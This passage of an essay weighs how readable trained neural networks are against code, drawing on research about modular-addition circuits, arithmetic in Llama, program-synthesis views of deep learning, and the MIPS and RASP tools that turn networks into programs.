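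In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. They examined hundreds of trained networks, plus two published by Zhong and colleagues, and studied all the units that share a frequency as one group. In both supposed types, the first layer's units arranged the inputs on the same disc, as the Pizza method would. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes one general algorithm behind both.

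These accounts all agree that the networks use circles at a few frequencies, but they disagree about how the networks combine the inputs. Still, Nanda and colleagues had described their network as fully reverse-engineered, and specialists were revising the middle of the explanation two years later. An explanation of the code for the same task, `(a + b) % 113`, needs no such revision.

A network can also look messier than it is because the reader has chosen the wrong tool. In networks that learned modular multiplication, an ordinary Fourier transform had found almost every frequency, which suggested a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a different transform makes the pattern simple, because the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶. Both 3⁶ and 2 × 4 = 8 equal 1 modulo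 7. If the numbers are arranged around a circle by their exponents, multiplying by one of them means moving a fixed distance around the circle.

### What researchers can recover from language models

Large language models are much harder to read, but researchers can sometimes trace a single step. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same units as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. It does not count around a circle of months, which had seemed likely because earlier work had shown that it arranges the months in one.

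Most of the addition takes place in 28 units, about 0.2% of the intermediate units in one layer. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24% when Feucht and colleagues switched these units off, but only to 86% when they instead switched off all the other intermediate units in that layer.

They also copied part of the model's internal state from one question to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from a question about months into a sum made the model output the hidden total in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high). This worked even for some questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where it had correctly reached 30 but then named the wrong month. A programmer debugging code would also look for which step went wrong.

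But Feucht and colleagues did not trace how the model converts the total into a month, where many of its errors arise. Their 28 units also do not account for part of the calculation for large numbers. They studied one model and only questions that require adding, so they warn against assuming that other models work the same way.

Research of this kind can therefore identify a mechanism and test whether the model relies on it, but it can't yet fully explain a large model. Furman notes in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that existing tools usually explain only a small part of a real language model. This limit matters most to someone who wants to know that a model will never do something, because finding one mechanism doesn't rule out another that produces the same behaviour.

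Some critics doubt that more effort will close the gap. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that complex systems don't reduce easily to simple mechanisms, and that over a decade of research suggests the approach may not produce useful results in practice. The work on Llama is a partial counterexample because it found a simple mechanism inside a large model, but arithmetic is unusually favourable because it has exact answers. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more narrowly that looking inside a model for equivalents of beliefs or desires is too fragile, and that researchers should ground such interpretations in the model's behaviour.

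### Whether training is a search for programs

If trained networks contain algorithms like the one for addition, they may have more in common with evolved programs than they appear to. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Furman proposed that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms that explain the data, using a practical amount of computation. A "program" here means a solution that combines simple steps, each using only a few inputs.

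The theoretical model for this is Solomonoff induction, which gives every program that fits the data a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. A program 10 bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. No computer can carry out the full method, and even approximations take exponentially long. Furman suggests that gradient descent reaches similar solutions by other means.

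The most direct evidence comes from networks that people have managed to read. Besides the addition network, Furman cites InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers traced its connections and found that a unit that responds to cars receives input from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Simpler units, such as edge detectors, help the network recognize many different objects, much as several parts of a program can call the same function.

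Other evidence is indirect. A network that generalises well from real photographs can also memorise the same photographs with random labels. Furman's explanation is that a short program can produce the real labels, while the random ones have to be stored as a long list. Mathematicians have also found that deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer weights than shallow networks need, and these functions tend to be built up step by step. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations when they learn from the same data, which might happen if they were finding the same few good algorithms. These findings fit the hypothesis, but each has other possible explanations.

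One objection is that most networks look nothing like programs. Furman replies with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists study a games console's processor by measuring and disabling single transistors. They would see a mess, because the same transistor helps to keep the score, draw the characters and play the sound, even though the chip is running a program. The multiplication network supports this reply, since it looked disorganised until somebody used a suitable transform. But the reply makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because an unreadable network never counts as evidence against it.

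Furman leaves two problems open. The first is how to define a program in a continuous space of weights. Comparing inputs and outputs isn't enough, because a memorised table of sums and the method with circles can give identical answers. Dividing the space into regions, one for each program, doesn't work either, because someone could gradually change the weights of a network with a certain subroutine until it no longer had one. The behaviour would change smoothly, with no natural point at which the subroutine disappears. Furman hopes that the mathematics of degeneracy, the redundancy that singular learning theory describes, will supply a definition.

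The other problem is how gradient descent finds good programs when it only uses information about small changes to the current weights. It can't find every program that a network could hold. In the comments, Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the key. An engineer could write one into a network's weights, but gradient descent would practically never find it from examples. A theory would have to explain why so many useful tasks are easier for gradient descent to learn than these functions.

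Commenters also objected to the name. One, who did a doctorate in a program synthesis lab, said "program synthesis" is already an established term for practical techniques that generate programs from specifications or examples, and suggested "program induction" instead. Furman answered that "induction" suggests predicting sequences, and that gradient descent seems to build a program gradually instead of trying candidates one by one. The commenter replied that trying candidates one by one is a standard synthesis technique, which weakens Furman's reason for preferring the term.

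Another commenter noted that a network with its weights is already a program, so the claim should be about simple functions. Furman disagreed, because two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. The distinction between a program and its function also matters to anyone reading a network, because they have to understand the calculation it performs, although a simpler one might give the same results. Even if Furman is right, the hypothesis suggests only that there may be an algorithm to find, not that networks are as readable as code.

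### Labels that prove nothing

Code may also be less readable than it looks. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument about models built from logic or probability. One example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make it seem easy to understand, but the calculations don't depend on them. With different labels, the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. With random strings for labels, the model would calculate exactly the same things but look much more obscure.

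Wentworth defines interpretability as connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. A variable called "tree" is no easier to verify than a unit in a network that seems to respond to trees, because in both cases someone has to test whether it tracks trees. The label may even do harm by making people think this has already been tested.

Researchers who study networks run the same risk when they name what they find. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a "preeclampsia" feature in a language model, named after a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The name is shorthand for several internal representations with subtly different contents. The label for Llama's circle of months was also accurate but suggested the wrong account of how the model adds.

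One reply accepts the argument but calls the title too strong, because a difference in size can matter. A probabilistic model that needs 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable. This seems right, and it shifts the dispute from the kind of model to how many parts each needs for the same job, which can be measured.

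Large simulators, such as those for weather or aircraft, suggest that size alone does not make a model unreadable. No single engineer can remember all the code, but teams can understand and repair it because people divided it into parts with separate purposes, wrote down those purposes and tested each part. The example therefore supports hand-written code more than evolved code, since evolutionary search does not favour dividing a program in this way unless the score rewards it.

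Evolved code partly supports both sides of the argument. An instruction such as `max(a, b)` returns the larger number whatever the variables are called. Given enough time, a reader can always work out what the code calculates, but may not know what the result represents. The Borg function is readable despite its misleading variable names because both its inputs come from known measurements. In a longer program, many intermediate values are several steps away from any measurement. Classical genetic programming doesn't name these values, and a language model's names for them can be as unreliable as its comments.

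A network's intermediate units have the same problem, so Wentworth's argument applies to both code and networks. Code has the advantage of familiar operations, which a reader can use to work backwards from an unknown value to known ones. Tracing values this way helps most when the path is short.

### Turning networks into code

If code is easier to read, one option is to train a network and then translate it into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated this with a system called MIPS (*Opening the AI black box*, 2024). It works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep a memory between items.

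MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then records the network's memory for many inputs and looks for a way to represent the recorded values as whole numbers or bits. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 fit the formula 1.5n + 0.2, with n equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can store n instead. Finally, it searches for short formulas that update these whole numbers or bits, and writes the formulas as a Python program.

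MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks (52%). GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 from examples alone and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. But Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that a network had already learned perfectly. The networks were also tiny, with a memory of at most 81 numbers and often only one.

MIPS sometimes failed on tasks that seem easy. It converted a network that keeps a running total modulo 3 but none of those for modulo 4 to 8, and it failed on the task of finding the largest number seen so far. In some networks, noise led it to assign a few wrong whole numbers, which was enough to keep it from finding the formula. Others stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent.

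A successful conversion makes new checks possible. MIPS converted a network that had learned to add binary numbers into a program that uses the method taught in schools, adding one column at a time and carrying a 1 when necessary. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones much longer than those the network was trained on.

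Converting a network into code doesn't guarantee that the result is readable, though. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without its simplification steps produced a Python program with five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. One line is `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`, and the output is `-d + 483`, so `d` holds 483 minus the answer. With the simplification steps, MIPS produced a Python program that is easy to understand because it keeps the last five numbers in five variables and adds them.

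*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extends conversion to transformers. It translates a network into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, then uses ablations and similar tests to look for a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. The method often recovers a simple program from small transformers that also work on inputs longer than those in training. This is some of the best evidence for Furman's hypothesis, but it comes from artificial tasks that have simple programs to recover, and it provides little evidence about networks whose task has no known short solution.

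### Comparing systems that can do the same things

Most comparisons between code and networks also compare a small system with a large one. Google's scheduling formula is far easier to read than Llama, but it can't answer a question about months. To measure how much the choice between code and a network affects readability, an experimenter needs a program and a network that do the same task about equally well.

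Code and a trained network can do modular addition equally well, and the code is much easier to read because it is one line, while the network has 227,000 weights. But the task suits code unusually well, because Python has a built-in operator for remainders. The network was also probably much larger than it needed to be.

An engineer can write any trained network as a Python program, with a few lines for the multiplications and a long table for the weights. The program gives the same answers as the network, apart from rounding, but it's no easier to understand, even though every instruction has an exact meaning. Two networks of equal ability can also differ in readability, as Kumar and colleagues found when they compared evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture. Writing a system as code helps when the code is short and its parts have separate jobs, but using a programming language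 doesn't ensure either.

Fair comparisons are rare because people mostly evolve programs for problems with a few meaningful inputs, and train large networks for tasks that no readable program can do, such as recognising pedestrians from pixels. A program evolved for such a task might need so many constants that it would resemble a network's table of weights.

A better experiment would use the tasks in between, such as the lunar lander, where Guo and colleagues' evolved program and trained network succeeded about equally often. An experimenter could give the program to one group of readers and the network to another, with the same time and any tools they like, and ask them to predict what the lander will do in new situations. Repeating this on harder tasks, with each program and network matched for performance, would show whether code keeps its advantage as it grows. Almost no study has held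 ability constant in this way, so we can't yet assume that large evolved programs share the advantage of small ones.
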